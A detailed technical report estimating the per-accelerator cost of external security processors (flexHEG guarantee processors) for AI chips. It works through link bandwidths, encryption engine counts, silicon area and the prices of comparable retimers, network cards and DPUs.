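# What an external security processor would cost per AI accelerator: FPGA and custom-chip routes

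## What is an external security processor, and which costs count?

An external security processor is a separate device on the data links of an AI accelerator that can inspect, encrypt or block the data passing through. AI accelerators are the chips that train and run AI models. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* gives Nvidia's Blackwell and Hopper GPUs, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as examples, at tens of thousands of dollars each. The idea of adding a security processor to them comes mostly from people who work on AI governance. If two states agreed to limit how they train AI, each would want proof that the other was complying, without having to open its own data centres to foreign inspectors. A device that both sides trust could check the work on site and report only whether it stayed within the limit.

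The main proposal is called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the reports that set it out. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds the accelerator, its memory and an auditable "guarantee processor", which sits between the accelerator and the outside world. Older texts, such as the *flex HEGs memo* (2024), use the term "secure processor" for the same part.

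### What the device does

The processor described in *Interim Report* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) verifies the origin and contents of incoming data. It encrypts outgoing data so that only the intended recipient can read them, and signs them so that the recipient can tell who sent them. It also blocks data that should not leave, monitors the instructions going into the accelerator, and produces signed statements about what the accelerator has done.

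*Part II* of the later series (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes how many accelerators in a cluster would exchange data. The operator first declares which devices will send to which. Each guarantee processor then finds the public keys of the devices on its list, either in a local table or by asking an outside authority for approval. It generates a random session key, loads that key into an encryption engine on its outgoing link, and sends the approved receivers a copy that only they can decrypt. The engine then encrypts the outgoing stream with AES-GCM, a standard method that also detects changes to the data, so accelerators outside the approved list cannot use what they receive.

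The same arrangement can count the computation used to make a model. Each processor logs the arithmetic operations that its own accelerator performs and attaches the log to outgoing data, and the receiving processor merges that log with its own. The log has a separate entry for each accelerator, because a single running total would count work twice whenever data went out and came back. At the end, the processor can sign a statement that making the model took fewer than a stated number of operations, and a regulator can check the signature without seeing the model. Under a stricter rule, the processor could block data that would take the total over a limit.

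These jobs need very different amounts of hardware. Petrie and Aarne estimate that the log for a million accelerators would take only about 30 MB. Encryption, by contrast, has to process every byte at the full speed of the link.

### Why a separate device

A governance scheme could in principle build on the security features already in accelerators, but chipmakers did not design them to resist a state that owns the data centre. According to the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), memory isolation and code verification on Nvidia's Blackwell depend on a protected environment in the host's main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. A state with its own data centre can mount such attacks without time pressure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues for separate devices that the parties vet together and could fit to existing chips, but acknowledges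 that this approach has its own technical problems.

The other argument for a retrofitted device is that it could arrive sooner than features built into the accelerators. Petrie and Aarne guess that accelerator makers would need one to four years to build such features into all leading designs. Older chips would then take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to drop out of frontier use, for a total of roughly four to eight years.

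There is a respectable case for building the security processor into the accelerator instead. Davidad, one of the proposal's originators, points out in the talk *flexHEG* that a future accelerator could carry the processor as an isolated block on its own die. That would avoid a second package, a second board and a second set of link circuits. It would also make it harder to divert accelerators before the processor is attached, a weakness of separate chips that Petrie and colleagues acknowledged in 2024. An external device costs more but is independent of the accelerator's maker, and whether that independence is worth the extra money depends on how much the parties trust the maker.

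### Interlocks, and three places to put one

A processor that only monitors the accelerator is much easier to build than one that all the traffic must pass through, which Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. Their monitoring version could be a card in a spare server slot that occasionally reads the accelerator's memory. It does not need to keep up with the link, but a sophisticated owner might feed it false readings. An interlock is harder to fool because data cannot bypass it, but it must run at line rate, the full speed of the link, to avoid slowing the accelerator down.

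This explains why sources seem to disagree about performance requirements. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists an auxiliary governance processor's much lower performance needs, compared with the main AI chip, as an advantage. Petrie and Aarne list high performance requirements as a drawback of the interlock. Both are right, because checking the rules requires little performance while handling the data on the link requires a lot. Petrie and Aarne would therefore like the guarantee processor to control the encryption hardware and read from a buffer on the link, rather than run the whole link itself. A cheaper variant would read the buffer and leave out the encryption.

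An external interlock can go in three places.

- **Host link.** The device sits on the 16-lane PCIe connection, the standard link inside a server, between one accelerator and its host computer. Programs and much of the input data arrive this way, so the device sees what the host asks the accelerator to do.
- **Network port.** The device sits on one 800 Gb/s port to the cluster network. It sees what servers send one another, which matters for large training runs. Petrie and Aarne think this the most promising spot for an outside developer, because a network card already occupies it and data centres can swap that card for another maker's.
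- **Scale-up links.** The device sits on the direct connections between accelerators, such as Nvidia's NVLink. These carry by far the most traffic of the three, about seven times as much as the PCIe link on Nvidia's H100 by Petrie and Aarne's figures. NVLink is also Nvidia's own technology, so an outside developer would probably need Nvidia's help.

A device in any single position misses some traffic. Data sent between accelerators over NVLink within a rack bypasses devices on both the network port and the host link. The claim that nothing enters or leaves except through an interlock holds only if every link has one or the enclosure blocks the links without one. The cost for one position is therefore a minimum for a complete system.

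### FPGA or ASIC

An FPGA, or field-programmable gate array, is a chip full of small logic blocks, memories and wiring that a configuration file connects into a working circuit. Loading a new file changes the circuit, so a developer can correct mistakes after delivery. The developer buys the chip from a catalogue and pays no upfront manufacturing costs. But configurable wiring takes up silicon and power, so an FPGA has to be larger and more expensive than a chip with a fixed circuit that does the same job. Petrie and Aarne also see advantages for governance: auditors can read the configuration in public, the chip's regular structure may make hidden changes easier to spot, and a developer can vary the layout of the same logic so that a saboteur in the factory cannot know what to attack. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues asked whether there was any good reason not to use three FPGAs per device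 and take a majority vote of their outputs. One drawback is that this triples the number of chips.

An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, has its logic fixed at manufacture. The developer completes a design, pays for the masks used to print it onto silicon, and has a chip factory produce it. Each unit can be smaller and cheaper than an FPGA doing the same job and use less power, but most of the money is spent before the first chip is delivered, and a serious error can require new masks. Auditors would compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. The rules an ASIC enforces can still be updated if it includes ordinary processor cores that run updatable software, but its encryption circuits cannot be changed this way. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, relays a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body,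 that hardware with a built-in encryption method needs replacing if that method falls out of use. An FPGA could be reconfigured to use a new method, if it had room.

### The costs that count

Four costs count here.

- The **bill of materials** is the sum of the parts in one unit: the processor chip, memory, connectors, power regulators and the circuit board.
- **Board space** matters because accelerator servers have little of it, and a device that does not fit forces a redesign of the server.
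- **Power** appears twice, as electricity and as heat that the cooling system must remove.
- **One-off engineering cost** covers design, verification, licences, masks and certification.

The developer pays for engineering once, however many units it makes, so the engineering cost per unit depends almost entirely on volume. A hypothetical engineering budget of $50 million adds $5,000 per device if 10,000 are made and $50 if a million are made.

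The costs here exclude the tamper-proof enclosure. Petrie and Aarne treat it as a separate project with its own engineers, and a device on a link would need some protection of this kind whether it used an FPGA or a custom chip.

The "price" of the main chip can mean at least three things. The single-unit list price is a distributor's catalogue price for one chip. The volume contract price is what a large buyer negotiates, usually in private, for thousands of chips. Manufacturing cost is what the maker spends on silicon, packaging and testing, and excludes its engineering costs and profit. The table shows all three for an invented chip, alongside an invented accelerator that sells for $40,000.

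| Kind of price | Invented figure | Share of accelerator's price | Bill for 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-unit list price | $10,000 | 25% | $1 billion |
| Volume contract price | $4,000 | 10% | $400 million |
| Manufacturing cost | $1,000 | 2.5% | $100 million |

The chip is the same in every row, but the cost per accelerator varies tenfold, from negligible to more than buyers are likely to accept.

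The same mistake is possible on the accelerator's side of the ratio. Nvidia's GPUs carry a relatively high margin, as Epoch AI notes, so their manufacturing cost is well below their price. If the invented accelerator cost $8,000 to make, the security processor would appear to cost more than the accelerator when its list price was divided by that figure.

The same mistake is likely when comparing FPGAs with ASICs, because an FPGA's price is easy to find in a catalogue, while an ASIC estimate usually starts from manufacturing cost. Comparing the two directly counts the vendor's profit for the FPGA but not for the ASIC. From here on, this report therefore gives the date, order volume and type of cost or price for each figure.

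### Published estimates

A limited search found no published estimate that itemises the cost of such a device, though one may exist. The flexHEG papers mostly give a target for unit cost. Petrie and Aarne list "minimal additional cost" as number 14 of their 25 design goals. Petrie and colleagues judged in 2024 that manufacturers could likely make the processor cheaply relative to the accelerator, but they gave no figure, and they listed the board space and power that encryption would need among their open questions. According to *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), cost, operational impact and lead time all need further investigation.

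The closest figure to a unit cost is a budget in the 2024 interim report. Petrie and colleagues mention a planned proof of concept, built from off-the-shelf components for less than $5,000 per unit. The AI processor would account for most of that, leaving less than $2,500 for everything else. This budget is a poor guide to the cost of a production device, because an AI processor that costs under $5,000 is not a frontier accelerator, its links are presumably slower, and the prototype was not meant to meet the full security requirements.

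Other published numbers are not costs per unit. Petrie and Aarne calculate that encrypting all NVLink traffic on an H100 would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and all PCIe traffic about 0.5%. Multiplying those shares by the accelerator's price would give a poor estimate of an external processor's cost. The shares are too high because purpose-built encryption circuits need less silicon than general arithmetic units doing the same work. The calculation also leaves out the external device's package, its board, and the hardware it needs to receive and retransmit every signal.

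Research papers on security hardware tend to give cost as chip area. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026), which covers a different kind of security module, reports that one complete module occupies 0.384 mm² in a 7-nanometre process, or 0.046% of the die of Nvidia's A100. The logic that enforces the security policy makes up 6% of the circuitry the design adds, and arithmetic and memory account for most of the rest. This fits the earlier point that the rules need little hardware and the data paths need much more. However, an area figure leaves out packaging, link circuits and the board.

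Petrie and Aarne suggest that designing the guarantee processor as a reusable circuit block would take 10 to 40 person-years of engineering, within a programme of $10 million to $100 million that also covers the enclosure and the checking software. Turning the circuit block into a finished chip would take further work.

The effect on performance is no better documented. Ansari, writing in April 2026, says that how much performance is lost by passing all of a chip's traffic through a guarantee processor is an open engineering question that the published literature has not addressed. If a cheap processor slowed a $40,000 accelerator by a hypothetical 5%, the owner would lose $2,000 worth of computing capacity per accelerator, and a more expensive processor that kept up with the link might be the better buy.

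## How much traffic must the processor handle, and how much circuitry does that take?

The size of an interlock depends first on the speed of its link. Nvidia usually quotes a link's speed as the total of both directions, whereas the 800 Gb/s of a network port is the speed in each direction. Network speeds are also given in gigabits (Gb) and chip links in gigabytes (GB), which are eight times larger. The H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink is therefore 450 GB/s, or 3,600 Gb/s, in each direction, which is 4.5 times the speed of an 800 Gb/s port. Converting the units without halving the total would give a ratio of nine.

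### Link speeds

The host link on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, carries 64 GB/s in each direction over 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0, according to Nvidia's technical article on Hopper. PCIe 6.0 doubles that. Nvidia's article on Rubin, the generation after Blackwell, lists 256 GB/s for both Blackwell and Rubin, which is 128 GB/s in each direction.

An 800 Gb/s network port carries 100 GB/s each way. According to the same article, the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of 72 accelerators, has 1.6 Tb/s of network speed per accelerator. That rack would need two network-port devices per accelerator, or one with twice the capacity.

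NVLink bandwidth has grown fastest. Nvidia's product page lists 900 GB/s per accelerator on Hopper, 1,800 GB/s on Blackwell and a preliminary 3,600 GB/s on Rubin, counting both directions. On Rubin, NVLink has 14 times the bandwidth of PCIe, up from 7 times on the H100.

### Why the device needs two sets of lanes

A link consists of several SerDes lanes, each with one transmitter and one receiver at either end. An interlock has to receive each signal, recover the bits and send them on from a new transmitter, because a device that only tapped the wires could not block or encrypt anything, and at these speeds the tap would also weaken the signal. The accelerator's link therefore ends at the interlock, and a second link begins on the other side. The interlock needs a full set of lanes for each link, so a 16-lane PCIe connection takes 32 lanes on the interlock.

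*Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026) reports that Nvidia's ConnectX-9 network chip runs 800 Gb/s Ethernet over four lanes of 200 Gb/s. A security processor placed in the cable would need eight lanes, four on each side. If it replaced the network card instead, it would need 20 lanes, four for the network and 16 for PCIe. The PCIe side would have to use PCIe 6.0, because 16 lanes of PCIe 5.0 carry only 64 GB/s and the network port carries 100 GB/s.

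The H100 has 18 NVLink connections, each with two pairs of wires in each direction. The link therefore has 36 lanes, and the security processor needs 72 to connect to both sides. Blackwell's lane count is inferred from its bandwidth. Its 18 connections carry twice as much data as the H100's, which would also take 36 lanes if each runs at 200 Gb/s. Rubin has 36 connections, which Chu and colleagues describe as custom "400G" circuits. An outside developer using ordinary 200 Gb/s lanes would need two per connection, or 144 for both sides, and would still have to match Nvidia's custom signalling.

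| Link | One way | Both ways | Lanes on the link | Lanes on the device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0, 16 lanes | 64 GB/s (512 Gb/s) | 128 GB/s | 16 | 32 |
| PCIe 6.0, 16 lanes | 128 GB/s (1,024 Gb/s) | 256 GB/s | 16 | 32 |
| 800 Gb/s network port | 100 GB/s (800 Gb/s) | 200 GB/s | 4 | 8 |
| NVLink, Hopper | 450 GB/s (3,600 Gb/s) | 900 GB/s | 36 | 72 |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 900 GB/s (7,200 Gb/s) | 1,800 GB/s | 36 (inferred) | 72 |
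| NVLink, Rubin | 1,800 GB/s (14,400 Gb/s) | 3,600 GB/s | 72 at 200 Gb/s | 144 |

The device in the last row would be very large. A Rubin rack has 36 NVLink switch chips for its 72 accelerators, so each switch chip handles two accelerators' worth of traffic, or 28.8 Tb/s in each direction. An interlock for one accelerator would handle the same amount, because each of its two sides would carry 14.4 Tb/s in each direction. Fitting one to every accelerator would take twice as much link circuitry as all the switch chips in the rack contain.

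The interlock would also have to sit close to the accelerator. In the Blackwell version of the rack, each accelerator's 18 connections run to 18 different switch chips, according to Lockwood, who documents such systems on a personal website. Further along the cables, the developer would need 18 small interlocks of four lanes each instead of one.

The PCIe case fits only servers with conventional host processors. In servers with Nvidia's Grace or Vera processors, the accelerator has a second connection to its host, called NVLink-C2C, and an interlock on PCIe would miss most of the traffic between them. Nvidia gives the speed of NVLink-C2C on Grace Hopper as 450 GB/s each way, and Vera Rubin doubles that to 900 GB/s, seven times the speed of PCIe 6.0. Vera and its two Rubin accelerators share a board, so there is no slot between them for an extra device. Chu and colleagues report that most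 Blackwell accelerators are in racks of this general design.

### Sizing the encryption

AES, the cipher inside AES-GCM, works on 128-bit blocks. It puts each block through 10 rounds of scrambling with a 128-bit key, or 14 with a 256-bit key. In a typical round, it replaces each byte using a fixed table, shifts the bytes, mixes them, and combines them with part of the key. A fast engine has a separate circuit for each round, so a new block can enter every clock cycle while earlier blocks move through the later rounds.

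An AES-GCM engine encrypts a running counter and combines the result with the data, instead of passing the data through the cipher. It can calculate the counter values ahead of time, so many engines can share one stream, and Petrie and Aarne note that the engines can do most of the work before the data arrive. A second circuit, the GHASH multiplier, computes a short tag that lets the receiver detect changes. *An Energy-Efficient Reconfigurable DTLS Cryptographic Engine for Securing Internet-of-Things Applications* (2019) explains that AES-GCM runs the cipher in the same direction for encryption and decryption, so one engine design can serve outgoing and incoming data.

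The number of engines needed depends on the clock speed. An engine that accepts 128 bits per clock cycle handles 128 Gb/s at 1 GHz, a moderate speed for an ASIC. An FPGA's configurable wiring slows its signals, so 400 MHz is a more cautious assumption there, which gives 51.2 Gb/s per engine. An 800 Gb/s port needs seven ASIC engines in each direction (800 ÷ 128 = 6.25, rounded up).

| Link | ASIC engines, each way | FPGA engines, each way | ASIC engines, both ways | FPGA engines, both ways |
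|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 20 |
| PCIe 6.0 | 8 | 20 | 16 | 40 |
| 800 Gb/s port | 7 | 16 | 14 | 32 |
| NVLink, Hopper | 29 | 71 | 58 | 142 |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 57 | 141 | 114 | 282 |
| NVLink, Rubin | 113 | 282 | 226 | 564 |

These are minimum counts. The four ASIC engines for PCIe 5.0 match the link with no spare capacity. The usual 16-byte tag also adds 0.4% to a 4,096-byte packet and 6% to a 256-byte one, so small packets would have to share tags on a full link. If the accelerator already encrypts its own traffic, as the H100 can on PCIe, the interlock needs the keys and a second set of engines to decrypt the data, inspect it and encrypt it again.

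Current products can handle the traffic in the network-port row. Nvidia lists encryption of data in transit at 800 Gb/s for BlueField-4, its latest DPU (a network card with its own general-purpose processor cores).

Published engine sizes are harder to find. In *Design Conductor 2.0*, Krishna, Krishna and Chin (2026) describe an AES core that their company's AI design system laid out in a 7-nanometre process. It measures about 333 micrometres on a side, or 0.11 mm², and handles over 400 Gb/s at 3.2 GHz. These are the company's own figures for a layout, and nobody has reported measurements on a manufactured chip. The core uses 128-bit keys and has no GHASH multiplier, so it does less than an interlock would need. But the design system was told that area did not matter, so a more compact core may be possible.

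Going from 10 rounds to 14 raises the area by 40%, to about 0.16 mm². Assuming the GHASH multiplier adds another 50% to 100%, a complete engine would take 0.23 to 0.31 mm², or roughly 0.2 to 0.4 mm² when rounded outwards. The network port's 14 engines would then take 3 to 6 mm², and Rubin's 226 would take 45 to 90 mm². These areas depend heavily on clock speed. At 3.2 GHz, 72 engines would cover Rubin's NVLink in both directions and take 14 to 29 mm².

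The same paper gives enough detail to estimate part of the logic an FPGA would need. An FPGA builds its logic from small lookup tables (LUTs), and Krishna and colleagues used 32 of them for each copy of the AES substitution table. An engine with 14 rounds has 16 copies per round, so its substitution tables take 7,168 LUTs, not counting the logic for mixing, key handling or GHASH. The substitution tables alone would take about 143,000 LUTs for PCIe 5.0, 229,000 for the network port and 4 million for NVLink on Rubin. Krishna and colleagues ran their FPGA core at 1 GHz, and at that speed these numbers would fall by more than half, but dozens of cores packed together are harder to run fast than a single core.

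### The flexHEG estimate

Petrie and Aarne calculate the shares of an H100's computing power by counting operations. They allow 14 rounds of four operations per byte, which they round to 50, and add half as much again for the tag, giving 75 operations per byte. They divide the total by the H100's peak rate for 8-bit integers, 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

- **NVLink:** 900 × 10⁹ bytes × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 3.4%, which they give as about 3%.
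- **Accelerator memory:** 3,000 × 10⁹ bytes × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 11%.
- **PCIe:** 128 × 10⁹ bytes × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10¹⁵) = 0.5%.

The PCIe formula printed in the paper mistakenly repeats the memory speed of 3,000 × 10⁹ bytes per second, which would give 11% again. The paper's answer of 0.5% is correct for 128 GB/s, the PCIe speed it uses elsewhere. The totals for both directions are the right inputs here because a device has to encrypt each outgoing byte and decrypt each incoming one.

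The 3% figure is far too low as an estimate of the computing time lost by encrypting on the GPU itself. It is a share of the GPU's peak rate, which only the matrix-multiplication units reach, and AES consists mostly of table lookups, shifts and bitwise combinations. Nvidia's preliminary figures give the H100's ordinary 32-bit integer units 30 × 10¹² operations per second, 1/66 of the peak rate. At 75 operations per byte, encrypting NVLink traffic would need more than twice that capacity. Even if every operation handled four bytes at once, it would use over half.

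The 3% figure probably overestimates the silicon area a separate device would need, because fixed circuits do not fetch instructions or move intermediate results through registers. By Petrie and Aarne's way of counting operations, the AES core of Krishna and colleagues performs about 18 trillion operations per second per square millimetre. The H100, made in a newer process, averages about 2.4 trillion per square millimetre over its 814 mm² die. The comparison favours the core because it includes no memory or links, but the gap of nearly eight times is large enough to allow for them.

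Petrie and Aarne present their figures as order-of-magnitude estimates, and for showing that encryption is affordable they are good enough.

### Buffers and packet parsing

Before the device can encrypt a packet or apply a rule to it, it has to find the header, identify the sender and receiver, and look up the right key. Doing this at 800 Gb/s is difficult. An ASIC running at 1 GHz receives 800 new bits each clock cycle, and an FPGA at 400 MHz receives 2,000, so their internal data paths have to be that wide. The device can receive about 24 million 4,096-byte packets per second, or more than a billion of the smallest Ethernet packets.

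A further problem with NVLink is that Nvidia controls the packet format. NVLink also detects errors and resends damaged packets, and an interlock would have to do both on each of its two sides. To do so, it would have to keep a copy of everything it sends until the other end confirms receipt.

The memory needed depends on how long the device holds the data. If the checks took 10 microseconds, a generous assumption for simple rules, the device would need 1 MB per direction for the network port and 18 MB per direction for NVLink on Rubin. Both would fit on a chip, since the H100 already has 50 MB of cache.

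Some of Petrie and Aarne's proposals need far more memory. In their scheme for counting operations, a device sends its log ahead of the data. Results that arrive while the data are still going out could make that log out of date, so the device may hold incoming data until it has finished sending. Sending 1 GB through an 800 Gb/s port takes 10 milliseconds, during which another 1 GB can arrive. Holding that much data requires separate memory chips, which must be fast because the device writes each byte and later reads it back. At full speed, the port would need 200 GB/s of memory bandwidth for incoming data alone, while BlueField-4 has 250 GB/s in total. By the same calculation, NVLink on Rubin would need 3,600 GB/s, more than the H100's high-bandwidth memory provides.

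They also suggest delaying data from outside the cluster by a few seconds, to make it harder to join several training runs into one. Each second of delay at 800 Gb/s takes 100 GB of memory, more than the 80 GB on an H100. Outside data would normally arrive much more slowly, so a scheme could limit its rate and use a smaller buffer. Only some connections lead outside, so buying this much memory for every accelerator makes little sense.

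### Rechecking the accelerator's work

A device that sees the data still has to rely on the accelerator's report of what it computed. Petrie and Aarne propose that the guarantee processor repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. They say it would be useful for the processor to have enough computing power to check one streaming multiprocessor, the basic block repeated across Nvidia's GPUs. By their count, that is 1/192 of a Blackwell chip.

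The fraction should be corrected to 1/160, which makes the target 20% larger. Nvidia lists 160 of these blocks for Blackwell Ultra, and Chu and colleagues report the same number for the original Blackwell. Blackwell performs 10 × 10¹⁵ operations per second on 4-bit numbers, so the checker would need to perform about 62 trillion per second. To match one block on Rubin, it would need about 156 trillion per second, based on Nvidia's figure for training.

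This takes a modest amount of silicon. Nvidia (2024) describes Blackwell as two dies, each as large as the manufacturing equipment can print. If each die is about the size of the H100's, one block's share of the area is 10 mm², including its portion of the cache, memory connections and links. The block alone might take half of that. As a rough assumption, the same circuits might need 8 to 20 mm² in an older 7-nanometre process.

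An FPGA would struggle to match a GPU's computing speed. Krishna and colleagues designed an AI accelerator for a large FPGA, with 5,129 floating-point units running at 125 MHz. If each unit completes one operation per clock cycle, the design performs 0.64 trillion operations per second, about a twelfth of what one H100 block can do with 16-bit numbers. Other designs could do better, since this one makes little use of the FPGA's built-in multipliers, but the gap with Blackwell is even wider.

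The checker also needs data to work on. Blackwell reads its memory at 8,000 GB/s, so a checker with 1/160 of its computing speed could need 50 GB/s if it read as much data per calculation. That would use about 40% of a PCIe 6.0 link's bandwidth in one direction.

Meeting the flexHEG target would be convenient, but the scheme does not depend on it. If a cheat falsified 1% of the calculations and could not predict which ones the device would check, 460 random checks would catch at least one false result 99% of the time. A much slower checker would take longer to complete those checks, but it would do badly only against an owner who cheats very rarely. Breaking a rule in a large training run generally takes a great many calculations, so a checker well below the target looks sufficient for governing such runs.

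### Which part takes the most room

A limited search found no published areas for the remaining parts, so the estimates below use assumed ones. For a 7-nanometre ASIC, they assume 0.2 to 0.5 mm² for each PCIe lane and 0.4 to 0.8 mm² for each faster network or NVLink lane. Buffers and packet parsing are assumed to take 2 to 4 mm² for each Tb/s of one-way link speed, which covers the 10-microsecond buffers but not buffers for longer delays. Encryption uses the 1 GHz engines.

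| Link | Lanes | Encryption | Buffers and parsing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCIe 5.0 | 6–16 mm² | 2–3 mm² | 1–2 mm² | 9–21 mm² |
| PCIe 6.0 | 6–16 mm² | 3–6 mm² | 2–4 mm² | 12–26 mm² |
| 800 Gb/s port | 3–6 mm² | 3–6 mm² | 2–3 mm² | 8–15 mm² |
| NVLink, Hopper | 29–58 mm² | 12–23 mm² | 7–14 mm² | 48–95 mm² |
| NVLink, Blackwell | 29–58 mm² | 23–46 mm² | 14–29 mm² | 66–132 mm² |
| NVLink, Rubin | 58–115 mm² | 45–90 mm² | 29–58 mm² | 132–263 mm² |

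The totals leave out the checker, the processor cores that run the rules, and the connections to external memory. On the host link, the lanes take the most space because PCIe spreads its traffic over many comparatively slow ones. At the network port, lanes and encryption take about the same space, and a checker at the full flexHEG target would take 8 to 20 mm², which could be more than everything else combined. On NVLink, lanes and encryption make up most of the chip, and the checker adds little area. Faster engines would shrink only the encryption circuitry.

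An FPGA has a different bottleneck because its lanes come in fixed numbers. A developer has to find a model with enough lanes at the right speed, then fit the encryption into the remaining logic. The network port, which needs eight lanes and 32 engines, is far easier to fit than even Hopper's NVLink, which would need 72 lanes and 142 engines.

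## What do comparable chips and cards cost?

Servers already contain chips that do parts of a security processor's job. Some receive and resend the signals on a link, some read the address on each packet, and some encrypt outgoing data. Their prices give a rough idea of what each part of the job costs. Most of the prices below are 2026 listings from distributors and resellers for orders of one to 120 units. A buyer who wanted 100,000 would almost certainly pay less per unit.

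### Retimers and switches

A retimer receives a high-speed signal and retransmits a clean copy, so the link can cover a longer distance. Marvell's 16-lane retimer for PCIe 6.0 has long-range link circuits for 16 lanes on each side, the same total of 32 as an interlock on the host link. But a retimer does not inspect the contents of the packets it passes on, so it cannot encrypt them or block those that break a rule. An interlock has to do this as well as everything a retimer does, so the retimer's price is a minimum for a host-link interlock made in similar numbers.

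In February 2026, *PT5161LXS*, a listing by the distributor Mouser, priced a 16-lane PCIe 5.0 retimer from Astera Labs at $92.52 for one and $69.08 each for 120. Orders of 240 or more required a quote. *Retimer Channel 354-FCCSP (22.8x8.9)*, a listing by the distributor DigiKey, priced the same chip at $92.87 in June.

Faster retimers cost more, but the price rises more slowly than the speed. In May, DigiKey charged $67.41 for Astera's PCIe 4.0 retimer, which runs at half the speed of the PCIe 5.0 version, so doubling the speed raised the single-unit price by 38%. Astera's executives told investors in August that PCIe 6.0 retimers sell for even more, according to AllMind's transcript, *Q2 2026 Astera Labs Inc Earnings Call* (2026). They gave no figure, but another 38% increase would bring the single-unit price to about $128.

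The same prices give a very low floor for the cost of the scale-up links. Mouser's price for 120 units works out at $2.16 per lane for the 32-lane retimer. At that rate, the 72 lanes needed for NVLink on Hopper or Blackwell would cost $155, and the 144 needed on Rubin would cost $311. The real circuits would cost more, because NVLink lanes run at least three times as fast as PCIe 5.0 lanes.

Retimers exist for faster lanes. Astera Labs (2026) announced a 3.2 Tb/s model for Ethernet and for UALink, an open alternative to NVLink. The company also makes modules that go inside 800 Gb/s network cables, one of the places where a network-port interlock could sit. For its own kind of link, either product's price would be a better lower bound on cost than the price of a PCIe retimer, but this report has no price for either.

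Unlike a retimer, a PCIe switch reads enough of each packet to decide where to send it, and buffers packets until the outgoing lanes are free. Astera Labs (2026) lists PCIe 6.0 switches with 32 to 320 lanes. A 32-lane switch could connect 16 lanes to the accelerator and 16 to the host, as a host-link interlock would. To work as one, it would need only the addition of encryption, rules and a processor to run them.

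Astera's largest switch has enough raw bandwidth for an interlock on Blackwell's NVLink, but not on Rubin's. Its 320 lanes carry 20.5 Tb/s in each direction, while the interlock would need 14.4 Tb/s across its two sides for Blackwell and 28.8 Tb/s for Rubin. Astera's switches do not use NVLink, so this compares bandwidth only.

The closest figure to a switch price is a forecast by Astera's president, who said in the same August call that the company's Scorpio X switches for scale-up links could bring in "well beyond $1,000" per accelerator in future AI systems. By Section 2's count, interlocks in the Rubin rack would need twice as much link circuitry as the switches. If the same ratio held for systems using Astera's switches, the interlocks would cost more than $2,000 per accelerator at Astera's prices, before any encryption. This is weak evidence because the company was describing its prospects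 to investors and the figure depends on how many switches each future system uses.

### Network cards with encryption

Nvidia's ConnectX-8 is the closest product to the network-port case. According to Nvidia's manual, it connects to the server through 16 lanes of PCIe 6.0 and to the network at 800 Gb/s. An interlock that replaced the network card would need the same two connections. All the models in the manual have encryption hardware and secure boot, which stops the card from running firmware that Nvidia has not signed.

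In June 2026, the reseller SHI listed the *NVIDIA ConnectX-8 C8180L* at a list price of $2,768. Saitech offered a closely related version, the *NVIDIA 900-9X81E-00EX-ST0 ConnectX-8 C8180 HHHL SuperNIC 800Gbs Host Bus Adapter*, for $2,080 that month, a quarter less. These prices are for a finished card, with its circuit board, power regulators and connectors, while the retimer prices are for a bare chip.

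The card reaches 800 Gb/s on a single link only with InfiniBand, a type of network common in AI clusters. On Ethernet it provides two 400 Gb/s links, as Nvidia's manual and Lenovo Press' *ThinkSystem NVIDIA ConnectX-8 8180 800Gbs OSFP PCIe Gen6 x16 Adapter* confirm. Petrie and Aarne note that the card has hardware to encrypt data passing through it, but neither they nor the manual's table of models gives its encryption speed.

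As sold, a ConnectX-8 would not be a trustworthy security processor. Its design is proprietary, so outside auditors cannot check the chip against a published design. Secure boot prevents other developers from loading new firmware without Nvidia's help. In normal use, the server's own software controls which traffic is encrypted, so the encryption is little use when the server's owner is the party under inspection.

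On the other hand, the card does much that an interlock could leave out, such as moving data directly between the memories of different servers. An interlock could therefore cost more or less than the card. Still, the card's price shows that a company with Nvidia's volume can sell a card with the right connections and some form of encryption for around $2,000.

It is unclear how much of that pays for the encryption. Nvidia sells the previous card, the 400 Gb/s ConnectX-7, with encryption turned on or off, and the two versions differ by only 1 W in typical power, according to Nvidia's manual. SHI's *NVIDIA ConnectX-7 MCX75310AAS-NEAT* showed the version without encryption at $1,823 in July, against a list price of $2,241. SHI's *NVIDIA ConnectX-7* showed a list price of €2,270.52 for a version with encryption. That price is in a different currency and under a part number from a different product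 line, so subtracting one price from the other would not isolate the cost of encryption. The two versions may well use the same chip, in which case any price difference reflects Nvidia's pricing policy more than its manufacturing costs.

The ConnectX-8 has twice the network speed of the ConnectX-7, but its list price is only 24% higher. Their selling prices differ by 14%, although these come from different resellers. Together with the 38% figure for retimers, this suggests that an interlock for a link twice as fast would cost much less than twice as much, provided the developer can use the latest link circuits. An interlock for 14.4 Tb/s might still be expensive, because it would need many more lanes as well as faster ones.

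### DPUs

The processor cores on a DPU can run software separately from the host. Nvidia lists the BlueField-3 B3220 with 16 Arm cores, 32 GB of memory, a built-in management controller, encryption and two 200 Gb/s network ports. The card is closer to a full guarantee processor than a plain network card, because its cores could run updatable rules.

Prices for this card vary widely. SHI's *NVIDIA BlueField-3 P-Series B3220* showed a list price of $8,430 and a selling price of $5,535 in July 2026. Technology Galaxy's *Nvidia BlueField-3 DPU with Hardware Encryption* listed the card at $3,504.75 in May, and Zoro's *BLUEFIELD-3 B3220 P-SERIES FHHL DPU* listed a sister model at $6,845.99 in June. The model number matters when comparing prices, because Nvidia also uses the BlueField-3 name for simpler network cards, which Lenovo Press lists separately from the DPU.

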